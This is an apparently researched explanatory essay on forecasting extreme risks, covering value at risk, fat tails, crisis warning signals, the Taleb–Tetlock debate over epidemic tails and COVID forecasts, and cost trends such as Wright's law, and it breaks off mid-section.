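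Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, often 1%. Take $100 million invested in the Dow Jones index. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to the index's 2,013 daily returns from 2015 to 2022. The average return is 0.031% and the standard deviation is 1.187%. On a bell curve, the worst 1% of days are more than 2.33 standard deviations below average, so

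value at risk = $100 million × (2.33 × 1.187% − 0.031%) ≈ $2.7 million

The portfolio should lose more than that on about 20 of the 2,013 days. That estimate is a reasonable guide to an ordinary bad day, but the same curve greatly underestimates the chance of extreme losses. On March 16, 2020, the Dow fell by almost 13%, or nearly 11 standard deviations. Under the curve, the chance of such a fall is less than 1 in 10^27, even though the data used to fit it include that day.

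Before the crisis of 2007–08, many banks estimated their risk from a few recent years, which had been calm. Suppose a bank measures a standard deviation of 0.6% in its daily returns and sets its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on 1% of days, at $1.4 million. If the standard deviation then rises to 2.4%, the bank will lose more than $1.4 million on 28% of days.

Rising correlations caused further trouble. Suppose a bank holds ten positions, each with a standard deviation of $1 million. If the correlation between each pair is 0.1, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio is $4.4 million. If the correlation rises to 0.8, it is $9.1 million, although no single position has become riskier. Something like this happened in the crisis, when investors who had borrowed heavily sold whatever they could, and assets that had seemed unrelated fell together. Many mortgage securities had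 also relied on house prices not falling nationwide at once.

### "25-standard deviation moves"

By August 2007, a Goldman Sachs hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. The bank's finance chief, David Viniar, told the Financial Times that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean a once-in-100,000-years event.

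Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out the real figure for a bell curve. The middle column below comes from their paper. The last column shows the same losses under a fat-tailed curve with the same standard deviation (Student's t with three degrees of freedom):

| Loss, in standard deviations | Bell curve: one day in every | Fat-tailed curve: one day in every |
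|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 days | 49 days |
| 3 | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 | 13,932 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 5 × 10^20 years | 19 years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10^135 years | 295 years |

The commentators' estimate of 100,000 years was therefore too short by a factor of about 10^130. Dowd and colleagues compare the odds of a single such day to those of winning the British lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. They conclude that the bank was either impossibly unlucky or incompetent, and clearly favor the second explanation.

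Under the fat-tailed curve, a 25-standard-deviation day comes about once in 300 years, which could plausibly fall within a bank's lifetime. They are therefore too quick to dismiss the defense that real losses are fat-tailed on the grounds that moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. Several such days in a row would still be incredible, so Goldman's estimate of the standard deviation was probably wrong too. If the true figure had risen tenfold, those days were only 2.5-standard-deviation moves.

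Partners at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management made a similar excuse in 1998, when they called the losses that destroyed the fund a "10 sigma" event. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb argues that such a loss is evidence against the bell curve used to measure it. Someone who began a million times more confident in the bell curve than in a fat-tailed curve should favor the fat-tailed curve by more than a trillion to one after a single 10-standard-deviation loss.

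But the two curves give nearly the same probability for losses of two standard deviations, so a bank couldn't tell from ordinary bad days that it was using the wrong one.

### Fitting only the largest losses

Extreme value theory is the main statistical repair. It ignores the ordinary days and fits a curve to the largest losses alone, on the ground that the tails of many different distributions have similar shapes. In one common version, the analyst picks a high threshold u and counts the k days out of n with larger losses. The chance of a loss greater than x is then

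(k/n) × (x/u)^(−α)

The tail index, α, measures how fast the probability of a loss falls as its size increases, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. The analyst estimates α from how far the k losses exceed the threshold.

Suppose a portfolio lost more than 3% on 40 of the last 2,000 days, and the estimate of α is 3. The chance of losing more than 15% in a day is 0.02 × 5^(−3), or 0.016%, which is about one day in 25 years. This is far more believable than the bell curve's answer. But with only 40 losses to go on, the standard error of α is about 3/√40, or 0.47. Another sample from the same market could easily give an α of 2.05 or 3.95:

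| Estimate of α | A loss of over 15% in a day comes once in |
|---|---|
| 2.05 | 5 years |
| 3 | 25 years |
| 3.95 | 115 years |

Even this range is too narrow, because large losses come in clusters, and 40 bad days may come from only three or four episodes. A lower threshold would supply more data, but it would also include ordinary days that provide little information about the tail. The method is reliable only if the record is long enough to include several crises and the next crisis resembles them.

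*Evaluating probabilities without model risk* instead sets a maximum probability for a loss without choosing a curve. Cantelli's inequality, a much older limit of this kind, puts the chance of a 15% loss at no more than 1 in 160 per day, using the Dow figures. This holds for any curve with that average and standard deviation, but the limit is too high for practical planning, because a bank that planned for such a loss twice a year would do hardly any business.

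### When the models disagree

*Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) compared the results of several accepted methods that banks and regulators use for measuring risk. The methods gave similar readings in calm periods but disagreed much more in market distress, and there was no obvious way to tell which was best.

For example, suppose returns have had a standard deviation of 1% for years, and then the market moves by 4% every day for 20 days. A model that weights the last 1,000 days equally estimates the standard deviation at 1.1%. One that gives each day 6% less weight than the day after it, a standard choice, estimates it at 3.4%. For the $100 million portfolio, value at risk is $2.7 million under the first model and $7.9 million under the second. A month earlier, both models would have estimated it at $2.3 million.

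According to VoxEU's *Model risk*, the same problem affects the models regulators use to spot danger to the whole financial system, because many of them take market-risk estimates as inputs. In *Risk models-at-risk*, Boucher, Danielsson and colleagues (2014) propose adjusting each model's forecasts by the size of its past errors. This should help with recurring errors, but if a model's record doesn't include a crisis, there are no crisis errors to base the adjustment on.

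### Economists and recessions

Economists did no better with recessions. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, checked growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 of 1,306 country-years, or 12%, so recessions are a little too common to count as tail outcomes here. This is how many of the 153 the private-sector consensus had foreseen:

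| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made almost identical forecasts, predicting six recessions by the first April. BNN Bloomberg (2019) quotes the economist Andrew Brigden as saying that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

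The consensus forecasts that people often cite as a failure of expert judgment are themselves aggregates, each the plain average of many forecasters' growth figures. In January 2008, the consensus was that the US economy would grow by about 3% in 2009, but it shrank by about 3%. Averaging didn't help because the forecasters mostly shared the same error.

The test is also harsher than it looks, because a growth forecast doesn't show how likely the forecaster thought a recession was. Suppose every forecaster sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 3% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. The average forecast is growth of 1.2%, which counts as a miss if a recession comes, even though a 30% chance of recession would have been a valuable warning.

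But forecasters probably didn't even see many of these recessions as risks. In April of the year before, their average growth forecast for countries heading into recession was about 3%, close to the average for all countries and years. An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack either the information or the incentive to predict a recession, since a false alarm can damage their reputation. Forecasters were also too cautious about booms, which points more to a lack of information than a lack of incentive.

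### The people who saw it coming

Some people warned of the 2008 crisis. The economist Nouriel Roubini described much of it to an IMF audience in 2006, and the investor Michael Burry bet heavily against risky mortgages. Their success seems to show that the right expert can beat both the models and the consensus.

People who predicted a crisis become known because the crisis happened, which is the selection problem that Lerch and colleagues described. Suppose 10,000 economists and investors make public forecasts. Fifty have real insight and foresee half of all crises, while each of the others has a 2% chance of predicting a crisis in any given year for no good reason. When a crisis happens, 25 insightful people and 199 lucky ones will have predicted it, so only about 11% of those who get the credit deserve it. About four of the lucky ones will also be right about the next crisis, which will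 make them seem insightful.

The bank analyst Meredith Whitney became famous for warning in October 2007 that Citigroup would have to cut its dividend, which it did. In December 2010 she predicted 50 to 100 sizable defaults by American cities and counties, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but defaults on that scale did not follow. These two forecasts are too few to show whether the first reflected skill or luck.

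Burry's forecast deserves more credit than a general prediction of crisis that happened to come in the right year, because he had studied the loans inside the mortgage securities and the losses came from the loans he expected to fail. It is still a judgment about one case, and his investors had no good way to know in 2006 that he was the expert to trust.

### A simple warning sign

A much cruder procedure might have worked better. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, with a crisis beginning in about 4% of country-years. It put a country in the "red zone" if, over the past three years, growth in business credit was in the top fifth of the sample and growth in share prices was in the top third. It did the same for household credit and house prices.

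In normal times, the chance of a crisis within three years was about 7%. In the business red zone it was 45%, and in the household red zone 37%. These are the results for different versions of the warning:

| Warning | Country-years flagged | Followed by a crisis within three years | Crises caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 75 | 34 (45%) | 20 of 50 |
| Household red zone | 114 | 42 (37%) | 21 of 44 |
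| Either | 170 | 61 (36%) | 32 of 50 |
| Both | 19 | 15 (79%) | 7 of 44 |
| Either, with looser limits | 515 | 103 (20%) | 41 of 50 |

The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. After accounting for how many other countries were also overheating, Greenwood and colleagues put the US risk of a crisis within three years at 31% in 2002 and 51% in 2006. Yet Hank Paulson, Tim Geithner and Ben Bernanke, who led the American response to the 2008 crisis, have described financial crises as largely unpredictable.

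The method sets its limits using the whole sample, which is a weakness because officials at the time could not have known about later years. But Greenwood and colleagues got similar results when they set the limits using only earlier data, and when they ended the sample before 2008. The 50 crises are also not independent, since many countries boomed and crashed together in the 2000s, and this problem is harder to fix.

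Value at risk would instead have indicated low risk during those booms, because it falls when markets are calm. Danielsson argues on his website, Models and Risk, that only credit growth and low risk really predict crises. If he is right, the calm that lowered the banks' risk estimates was a warning sign.

### What the false alarms would cost

No crisis followed within three years of 109 of the 170 warnings from either red zone. Some of these warnings were early. For example, the American warnings of 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms because the crisis there began in 2007, but an official who heeded them might have done a lot of good.

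Greenwood and colleagues consider a forceful response, such as making banks hold much more capital. They assume that it would make a coming crisis 30% less severe, and that it would cost 1% of GDP a year for two years if no crisis was coming. Based on earlier studies, they estimate the total cost of a crisis at about 150% of a year's GDP, most of it from output that never recovers.

On those figures, responding to 109 false alarms would cost 218% of a year's GDP. Softening the 32 crises the warnings caught would save 32 × 0.3 × 150%, or 1,440%. To break even, the policy would need to make crises only about 5% less severe. Greenwood and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which doing nothing makes sense only if the response hardly works.

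They acknowledge that nobody has rigorous estimates of how well such policies work, so the calculation depends on an assumption. They also found that growth was about normal after false alarms, which they take as a hint that false alarms do little harm. But those warnings were ignored, so the growth that followed doesn't measure what a government would lose by cutting off credit in a healthy boom.

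The red zone caught 64% of crises, whereas the consensus of economists in April of the year before caught only 3% of recessions. When the consensus did predict a recession, it was right 5 times out of 13, or 38%, about the same as the red zone's 36%. The comparison is rough, since the red zone counted as right if a crisis came at any time in the next three years.

### What option prices imply about a crash

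Option prices reflect bets that traders make with real money. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, so it pays off when the market falls. Suppose an index stands at 100, a one-year put at 81 costs $1.62, and a one-year put at 80 costs $1.50. A trader who buys the first and sells the second pays 12 cents and collects $1 if the index ends the year at 80 or lower. If we ignore interest, these prices seem to imply about a 12% chance that the index will fall by 20% or more.

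But traders pay extra for insurance, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. A dollar is worth more after a crash, when investors are poorer and credit is scarce. If a dollar is worth m times as much in a crash, then

implied odds = m × true odds

An implied probability of 12% therefore means a true one of 8% if m is 1.5, 5% if m is 2.6, and 3% if m is 4. Nobody can observe m directly, and it probably rises when people are frightened. So a jump in option prices can mean that a crash has become more likely, or that investors will pay more to protect themselves against the same risk.

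Past returns can't show how large the premium is. Sellers of put options on share indexes have made money on average, as they would if option prices overstated the risk. But they would also have made money if the prices were fair and there were fewer crashes than expected.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, fell 5.5% on November 5, 2026, leaving it about 12% below its October record. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Falls of 10% from a peak are common, so the Nasdaq's drop is a modest test of forecasting, and a fall in share prices isn't a financial crisis.

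The VIX, which measures the volatility that S&P 500 option prices imply for the next month, gave little early warning. In early October, implied volatility was falling as worries about oil and interest rates eased (Traders Magazine, *Volatilities Fall on Oil/Yield Reprieve as the S&P Rallies Into Earnings Season*, 2026). The following week, the VIX rose 5 points to 20 as investors bought protection against losses (Traders Magazine, *Scramble for Downside Hedges Fuels VIX Surge Ahead of MegaCap Earnings*, 2026). It briefly passed 30 on November 20 (EconoTimes, *VIX Rises Above 30 as AI Investment Concerns Hit U.S. Tech Stocks*, 2026).

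If returns follow a bell curve, a VIX of 15 implies about a 1% chance that the S&P 500 will end the month at least 10% lower. A VIX of 20 implies 4%, and a VIX of 30 implies 12%. Option prices signaled more risk about three weeks before the Nasdaq's worst day, but a VIX of 20 is close to the long-run average, and the strongest signal came after much of the decline.

Bank of America's monthly survey asks fund managers to name the biggest tail risk. In August, the most common answer was an AI bubble, chosen by 32% (许, *美银全球基金经理调查*). By September, it was a surge in bond yields (Investment Week, *Fund managers view spike in bond yields as biggest tail risk*, 2026). The share naming an AI bubble was down to 23% in October, then jumped to 34% in November, after the fall (Коммерсантъ, *Bank of America*, 2026).

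These answers can't be scored, because a manager can call something the biggest tail risk and still think it has a 1% chance. The October survey also asked more directly whether there would be an AI bubble in 2027, and 45% of managers said yes and 42% said no, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026).

The managers' trades were less ambiguous. On the whole, they bought technology stocks before the fall and sold them after it. In early October, the share of managers holding more technology stocks than their benchmark exceeded the share holding less by 37 percentage points, the widest gap since August 2020. By November the gap had shrunk to 12 points, the largest monthly cut since 2006, as John (2026) reports in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*.

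Two mechanical rules based on the same survey did better. One signals "sell" when managers hold 4% or less of their money in cash, and the other when a measure of optimism rises above 8. Both conditions were met in August, about two months before the Nasdaq's peak, with cash at 3.5% and the optimism measure at 9.3. But cash had been at least as low in February, so the cash rule must also have signaled "sell" then, about eight months before the peak.

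## Does a good probability tell you how bad the event would be?

Morgan Stanley correctly predicted the subprime crisis but still lost billions of dollars, because the result of its trades depended on how deep the crisis would be. Taleb explains in *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions* that the bank had set up its trades to profit from a small fall in the market, and that they lost heavily when the fall was much larger.

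Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish "binaries" from "vanilla" exposures. A binary has only two outcomes, such as whether a candidate wins. A vanilla exposure, a term from options trading, varies with the size of the event, as the damage from a war does. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets mostly deal with binaries, whereas most real risks are vanilla. Taleb and Tetlock warn that using binary bets to insure against vanilla losses can be disastrous.

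The more likely outcome can differ from the one worth betting on. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. If there is a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall, the market falls by 2.3% on average, so the trader is right to do both.

Taleb and Tetlock agreed in 2013 that a good probability doesn't tell you how bad the event would be. They have since argued, partly in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, over whether this makes forecasting tournaments useless for large risks.

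### From a probability to an expected loss

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an epidemic that kills more than a million people (an invented figure). Multiplying the two numbers gives 20,000 expected deaths a year, but that assumes every such epidemic kills exactly a million. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the full formula. If K is the threshold and P(x) is the probability of a toll above x, then

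expected harm above K = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, from K to infinity

The integral adds up the chances of passing every higher threshold. If the tail follows a power law, P(x) equals P(K) × (x/K)^(−α), where α is the tail index used earlier for market losses. For α above 1, the integral comes to K × P(K) / (α − 1), so

expected harm above K = α/(α − 1) × K × P(K)

For α of 1 or less, the integral grows without limit and the expected harm is infinite. No epidemic can kill more people than there are, however, so the last two columns stop the integral at 7.7 billion deaths, the world's population in 2020:

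| Tail index α | Multiplier, no limit | Multiplier, with limit | Expected deaths a year, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 30,000 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 6.9 | 140,000 |
| 1 | infinite | 9.9 | 200,000 |
| 0.62 | infinite | 77 | 1.5 million |

The forecast is 2% in every row, so a Brier score can't distinguish between them. For a bell curve, the average event beyond a threshold of three standard deviations is only 1.09 times the size of the threshold, and this multiplier gets closer to 1 further out. The probability of crossing a threshold is therefore nearly enough to indicate how bad the event would be for thin-tailed quantities, but not for fat-tailed ones.

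For any given tail, doubling the probability doubles the expected harm, so Taleb and colleagues go too far when they conclude in the 2023 paper that skill at predicting the probability "provides no information" about the expected harm. But they are right that the probability alone can rank two risks in the wrong order. With the population limit, a 1% chance with an α of 1.1 means 69,000 expected deaths a year, more than twice as many as a 2% chance with an α of 3.

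### How a small error becomes a large one

Planners often start from a probability and need to know how large an event to prepare for. The Dutch, for example, design sea defenses for floods expected once in 10,000 years. Under a power law, the event size corresponding to a probability P is proportional to P^(−1/α). If the probability is wrong by a factor of ten, the size is wrong by a factor of 2.2 when α is 3, 8.1 when α is 1.1, and 41 when α is 0.62.

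The 2023 paper also proves that the error in size can be infinite even when the error in the probability is small. In the proof, the probability is uncertain and can be arbitrarily close to zero, where the corresponding size has no limit. If we knew that a forecaster's probabilities were always within a factor of two of the true ones, the size would be within a factor of about three, even for an α of 0.62. But nobody can establish such a bound for very rare events without thousands of scored questions.

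Epidemics also amplify errors because they grow exponentially, as *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) emphasizes. One case that grows at a continuous rate of 20% a day becomes about 400 cases after 30 days. At 15% it becomes about 90, and at 25% about 1,800. If 15% and 25% are equally likely, the average is about 950, more than double the figure for 20%. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore raises the expected number of cases.

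### How fat is the tail of epidemics?

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million because a few epidemics, such as the Black Death, killed far more people than the rest. They fitted a power-law tail to the 25 largest and estimated 1/α at 1.62, so the tail exponent α is about 0.62.

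Taken literally, that means an infinite average. Cirillo and Taleb call it "apparently" infinite because an epidemic can't kill more people than exist, and they use a transformation that accounts for this limit. Their corrected average for all the epidemics is 7 million deaths, about 40% above the simple average.

The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.52, which gives α a 95% range of about 0.4 to 1.7. Across that range, the multiplier for the invented epidemic risk above runs from about 2.5 to 400, even with the population limit. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data might make the average finite, though they think it would still be too unstable to use. When they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, or dropped up to seven epidemics at a time, α stayed below 1. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few bad records, but these tests don't measure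 the effect of epidemics missing from the records.

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, object that the sample has "astounding selection bias". Its first epidemic from sub-Saharan Africa is HIV/AIDS, and they think thousands of unrecorded outbreaks may have killed more than 1,000 people each. Taleb and colleagues reply that extreme value theory works by deliberately studying extremes.

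Both have a point, but about different numbers. Missing outbreaks of a few thousand deaths don't affect α, which Cirillo and Taleb estimated from epidemics with at least about 200,000 deaths, but they do affect the estimated chance that a new outbreak becomes that large. Five of the 72 epidemics, or 7%, killed 15 million people or more. If 2,000 outbreaks had really passed 1,000 deaths, the share would be 0.25%. Missing large epidemics are more of a problem for α, and there could be many of them in places that left few records.

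Ioannidis and colleagues also suggest that a gamma distribution fitted to the logarithms of the death tolls might do as well as Taleb's curve. But the resulting distribution of death tolls also has a power-law tail, so it would not remove the basic problem.

Their better argument is that learning more about a disease can lower the limit on how many people it could kill, even if the tail keeps its shape, as Taleb and colleagues maintain. If a virus kills at most 1% of the people it infects, it can't kill more than 77 million people out of 7.7 billion. With an α of 0.62, that cuts the multiplier from 77 to 12. The lower limit isn't certain, because the virus could still mutate, as Taleb and colleagues point out.

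### The forecasts of 2020

COVID-19 turned out to be a large pandemic. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* cites the World Health Organization's estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

Ioannidis and colleagues list forecasts that were far too high. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, and 896 people died. But Ioannidis himself had estimated in April that there would be fewer than 40,000 US deaths that season, as Gelman (2020) points out in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. There were about 123,000 by the end of June. Ioannidis and colleagues acknowledge that his forecasts failed too.

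Some of the high forecasts are hard to judge because they assumed that people would do nothing. If a forecast frightens people into staying home, a low death toll doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Gelman adds that a critic of the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson treated the upper ends of Ferguson's ranges as predictions, even though the upper end of a range should usually be higher than the actual outcome.

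Combining forecasts helped in the short term, but not reliably. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead by 24 teams. Combined forecasts did best overall. But during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when hospitals most needed a warning, the ranges that should have contained the actual number of cases 95% of the time did so less than half the time.

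*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* is less favorable to pooling, finding that about two-thirds of the case models did worse than assuming no change and that combined models were no better than other kinds. The two evaluations measured error differently, and only the first gave credit for a well-chosen range. Deaths were easier to predict because they follow cases by several weeks. Cramer and colleagues (2022) found that two-thirds of the death models beat a simple baseline and that a combination of many models was the most consistently accurate.

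Health experts also underestimated the pandemic. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople to make four predictions about the rest of the year, each as a range that should have a 75% chance of containing the answer. Well-calibrated ranges would have contained three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8, and the laypeople's contained fewer.

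Superforecasters did no better on at least one important question. Scott Alexander recounted in April 2020 that, on February 20, they gave a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 reported COVID-19 cases a month later. The count did exceed 200,000. One miss at 3% is weak evidence against them, and these groups answered different questions, so their results can't be ranked. None of these results test forecasts made before the pandemic about its total toll, for which the fat tail matters most.

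### Tetlock's reply to the "masquerade" charge

Taleb and colleagues used the pandemic to attack forecasting tournaments in general. They called superforecasting a "masquerade" and wrote that using tournaments to assess tails "violates elementary probability theory". They argued that Brier scores suit yes-or-no questions, but that risk managers need to know how large extreme losses could be. They regard any quantity with a tail exponent (α) of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice, because its average stabilizes too slowly. With an α of about 1.13, an average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve.

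Tetlock and colleagues answered that the tournaments' sponsor wanted better probabilities on questions that would resolve soon, so that analysts could learn from their mistakes, and that estimating tails was never the goal. They compared the criticism to dismissing a method that improves eyesight by 30% because people still can't see predators miles away. They also noted that Taleb had praised Tetlock's earlier study, which used the same kind of score, when its results made experts look bad.

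This is a good defense of the original tournaments, but it's less help to anyone who cites superforecasters' records as a reason to trust their estimates of catastrophic risks, like those they gave in the 2022 existential-risk tournament.

Tetlock and colleagues then use signal detection theory, which separates a forecaster's skill from the choice of when to sound an alarm. A lower alarm threshold catches more real threats but causes more false alarms. These are their rough figures:

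| Real threats caught | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

On this view, Tetlock's program lowers the false-alarm rate in every row, while Taleb urges society to move down the table. The two are compatible, but skill matters least in the bottom row, where the aim is to miss almost nothing. If 10 of 1,000 possible disasters are real, superforecasters would raise about 890 false alarms to catch 99% of them, and ordinary forecasters about 950, so better forecasters at this level of skill help little.

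The table may also be too favorable to superforecasters on the risks that worry Taleb, because the tournaments mostly left out rare events. Even Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefits of their methods to fall toward zero for such events.

### Can precaution do without probabilities?

Taleb and colleagues want society to have "evidence of no harm" before it takes a risk that threatens survival, instead of waiting for evidence of harm. They limit this rule to systemic risks that multiply, such as contagion. It doesn't cover car crashes, because one crash doesn't cause thousands more. They also accept that some alarms are frivolous.

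Tetlock and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide which alarms are frivolous. People have warned that genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could cause worldwide catastrophe. If a frightening story is enough to stop a technology, anyone who can invent one has a veto. Anyone who instead dismisses the story is tacitly judging it too improbable, and might as well make that judgment explicit and open to testing.

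The arithmetic supports Tetlock here. A precaution is worth its cost if

probability > cost / harm avoided

If the harm is infinite, the right-hand side is zero, and society would have to act on every story with any chance of being true. With a finite harm, the answer depends on the price. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion:

| Precaution | Cost | Loss avoided | Worth it if the chance is above |
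|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine for travelers | $5 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5% |
| Stockpile of masks and tests | $50 billion | $1 trillion | 5% |
| Long lockdown | $2 trillion | $5 trillion | 40% |

Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in fall 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. Using invented costs for each policy, the president should quarantine travelers at either probability and stockpile supplies only at 10%, but should not lock down at either.

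Taleb's case is therefore strongest for measures with small downsides, because any plausible probability of disaster is high enough to justify them. Taleb and colleagues favor early measures of this kind, such as masks and quarantines for travelers, and describe lockdowns as a result of acting late. For measures with large downsides, we need a decent probability estimate and an honest estimate of the harm they do, which could itself be extreme. Ioannidis and colleagues compare a long lockdown to fire insurance that costs more than the house, and cite an estimate that it could cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025.

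### Where the two sides still disagree

In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues say the term "false positives" doesn't suit insurance and deny that the two programs are complementary. They say the 2013 paper shows the exact opposite, and that this is why Taleb refused to take part in the intelligence agency's tournament. They also ask whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any real decision. It probably wouldn't, but the change in Tetlock's pandemic example is much larger.

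Tetlock and colleagues had challenged Taleb to match their openness by sharing the results of his strategy for hedging against market crashes. The reply makes the fair objection that it is unscientific to judge a mathematical claim by one fund's track record. But it then asks why superforecasters aren't rich if they are so good, and wealth is hardly a better test.

A compromise is possible because the formula's second term is built from probabilities. Tournament organizers could ask forecasters for the chance that an epidemic kills more than 1 million people, more than 10 million and more than 100 million, then estimate a tail index from how quickly the probabilities fall. Taleb argues that it takes an infinite series of yes-or-no bets to reproduce an open-ended loss. That matters less for deaths, which can't exceed the population, so a few well-chosen thresholds would capture most of the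 expected harm. Tetlock and colleagues agree that estimating tails would require forecasts of whole distributions and a different scoring rule, such as the logarithmic score.

Forecasts of severity are hard to check. If the chance of more than a million deaths is 2%, the chance of more than 10 million is 0.16% with an α of 1.1 and 0.002% with an α of 3. If 0.16% is correct, it would take about 10,000 independent questions to tell the two forecasts apart reliably by Brier score. Imperfect records of 25 disasters are therefore better evidence about the size of the worst epidemics than any forecaster's track record.

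## Do trend lines beat specialists on technological change?

Unlike death tolls from epidemics, which swing between extremes, the costs of many manufactured goods fall fairly steadily for decades. Farmer and Lafond report in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) that a watt of solar panel capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Trend lines are most likely to beat specialists when the record is this steady. Extreme outcomes in technology can also be beneficial, such as an energy source becoming far cheaper than most forecasters thought plausible.

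### Two rules for falling costs

Gordon Moore, a former head of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls by a fixed share each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, links cost to experience instead. The cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles:

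Moore: future cost = present cost × (1 − yearly fall)^years

Wright: future cost = present cost × (1 − fall per doubling)^doublings

A hypothetical pump costs $100, and its cost has been falling by 10% a year. Cumulative production has doubled every two years, so each doubling has cut the cost by 19%. Under Moore's law, the pump will cost 100 × 0.9^10, or $35, in ten years. Wright's law gives the same answer, 100 × 0.81^5, if cumulative production keeps doubling every two years. If sales slow and cumulative production doubles only every five years, Wright's law gives $66, while Moore's law still gives $35. Anyone who uses Wright's law therefore has to forecast production first.

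### Testing the rules on old data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for predicting costs on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. They fitted each formula only to data from before a given past year, then compared its forecasts with what happened next, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past costs well but forecast so poorly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

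The two laws were almost equally accurate because production of most of these technologies had grown exponentially, as in the pump example. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate, and the two laws' errors were usually in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts would remove little of the error.

Farmer and Lafond worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. In their version of Moore's law, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks never wear off. If K is the typical size of a shock and m is the number of past yearly changes used, a forecast h years ahead has

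error variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. The second comes from misestimating the average rate of change, which adds to the error every year. For a ten-year forecast, the variance is 30K² if the average is estimated from 5 yearly changes and about 13K² if it is estimated from 33.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts of 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. To correct this, they let part of each year's shock carry over into the next. They chose the size of the carry-over to match the same errors, so the final version's good fit is not an independent test, although they adjusted only one number.

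With their figures for solar panels, the corrected formula gives these forecasts from the 2013 price, in 2013 dollars per watt:

| Year | Median forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
| 2026 | $0.22 | $0.04 to $1.21 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

According to *Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026), panels cost 11 cents a watt in China and 30 cents in the United States in September 2026. In 2013 dollars, that is about 8 and 21 cents. The American price, which tariffs push up, is almost exactly on the trend line. The Chinese price is the fairer test, since China makes most of the world's panels, and the formula gave about a one-in-nine chance of a price that low. Both prices are inside the forecast range, but this is a weak test because the range is so wide, from 4 cents to $1.21.

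### Specialists and models on energy costs

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared specialists' survey estimates of the future costs of six energy technologies with the forecasts that versions of the two laws would have produced from various past years. They checked both against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts.

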